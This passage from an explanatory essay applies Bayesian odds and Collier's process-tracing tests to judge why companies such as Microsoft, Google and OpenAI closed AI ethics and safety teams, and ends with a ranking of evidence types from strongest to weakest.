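Counting OpenAI's cases as one event may be too strict, since they happened over more than two years and affected different kinds of work. But even six independent closures would give odds of only about 3 to 1 if each were 1.2 times as likely under the product explanation. Adding one event each for Twitter and Meta to the three in the last row would give about 2.5 to 1.

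These numbers are all assumptions, and nobody has measured how much more likely a closure is under one motive than another. But the calculation shows why a full count of closures would be more useful than more news stories. Among the 15 companies, the product explanation predicts an average of three closures a year, and the conviction explanation predicts one or two. A researcher who knew the actual number could compare it with both predictions.

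### How one recording can outweigh many closures

A researcher can look more closely at how one decision happened instead of adding cases, which political scientists call process tracing. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests of an explanation. In each test, the researcher looks for a piece of evidence they would expect to find if the explanation were true.

| Test | If the evidence turns up | If it doesn't | Example |
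|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The explanation becomes slightly more plausible | It becomes slightly less plausible | A team closes just after its sponsor leaves |
| Hoop | The explanation remains possible | Researchers can reject it | A company that closed a team because it could not afford it must have been short of money |
| Smoking gun | The evidence confirms the explanation | The explanation becomes somewhat weaker | An executive privately tells staff why he is cutting their team |
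| Doubly decisive | The evidence confirms the explanation and eliminates its rivals | Researchers can reject it | No single piece of evidence about these closures is this strong |

Google and Microsoft were highly profitable, which rules out the explanation that they could not afford their teams. The Montgomery recording is close to conclusive evidence of why Microsoft made its October 2022 cut.

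Collier warns that the same evidence can belong to different tests, depending on what a researcher already knows. His example is the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse's trainer is found dead with a surgical knife. If such a knife is extremely unusual, it proves that he meant to harm the horse. If it is slightly unusual, it only raises suspicion. Similarly, the recording is strong evidence about the October cut but much weaker evidence about Microsoft's decision to close the rest of the team five months later.

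In a note added in 2019, Collier recommends newer methods that treat the strength of evidence as a matter of degree, as the odds above do. Suppose a recording of an executive blaming a cut on pressure to release products emerges in 20% of cases where that is the real reason, and in 2% of cases where it isn't, when the executive might say it to spare the team's feelings. The recording then multiplies the odds by 10. It would take 13 closures, each multiplying the odds by 1.2, to have the same effect.

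Finding no recording of an executive privately explaining a closure would lower the odds that the company was in a hurry by only about a fifth, because most such explanations never become public. The lack of a recording about the Mission Alignment team is therefore very weak evidence that OpenAI was not in a hurry.

Direct evidence for one motive also does not always count against another. *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011), a supplement to Collier's article, explains that two causes can independently produce the same result, so confirming one does not test the other. Montgomery's managers could have both wanted faster releases and found the ethics team annoying. The odds calculation assumed that only one explanation was true, which is another reason not to take its results literally.

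### Ranking the evidence

For judging why companies closed or reorganised these teams, the available evidence ranks roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest:

1. **Reasons that executives gave privately at the time.** The Montgomery recording is the best example, although a manager may give his staff a kinder reason than the real one.
2. **Decisions about scarce resources.** OpenAI's refusals to give Superalignment more compute reveal what executives valued when they had to choose. They would rank higher if the evidence for them were not mostly anonymous.
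3. **Dates and financial accounts.** These are usually reliable, but they are better at ruling out explanations than at proving one. For example, Gebru's email can't explain Google's demand for a retraction, which came first.
4. **Later testimony and recollections.** Witnesses under oath risk punishment for lying, but they can still misremember or lack access to the decision. Their evidence is most useful when it hurts their own side.
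5. **Public explanations and accusations.** Companies and former staff both choose what to disclose, and outsiders often can't check it.
6. **The closure itself.** It shows that a company no longer wanted to keep a team in its existing form, but almost any motive could explain that.

The ranking is only a guide, since a detailed public statement can be more useful than a vague private one. Some cases are also much better documented than others. There is evidence of the first and third kinds for Microsoft's October cut, and of the second kind for Superalignment's shortage of compute. For Mission Alignment, there is little evidence beyond OpenAI's confirmation of the closure, so any account of the company's motive is mostly a guess.
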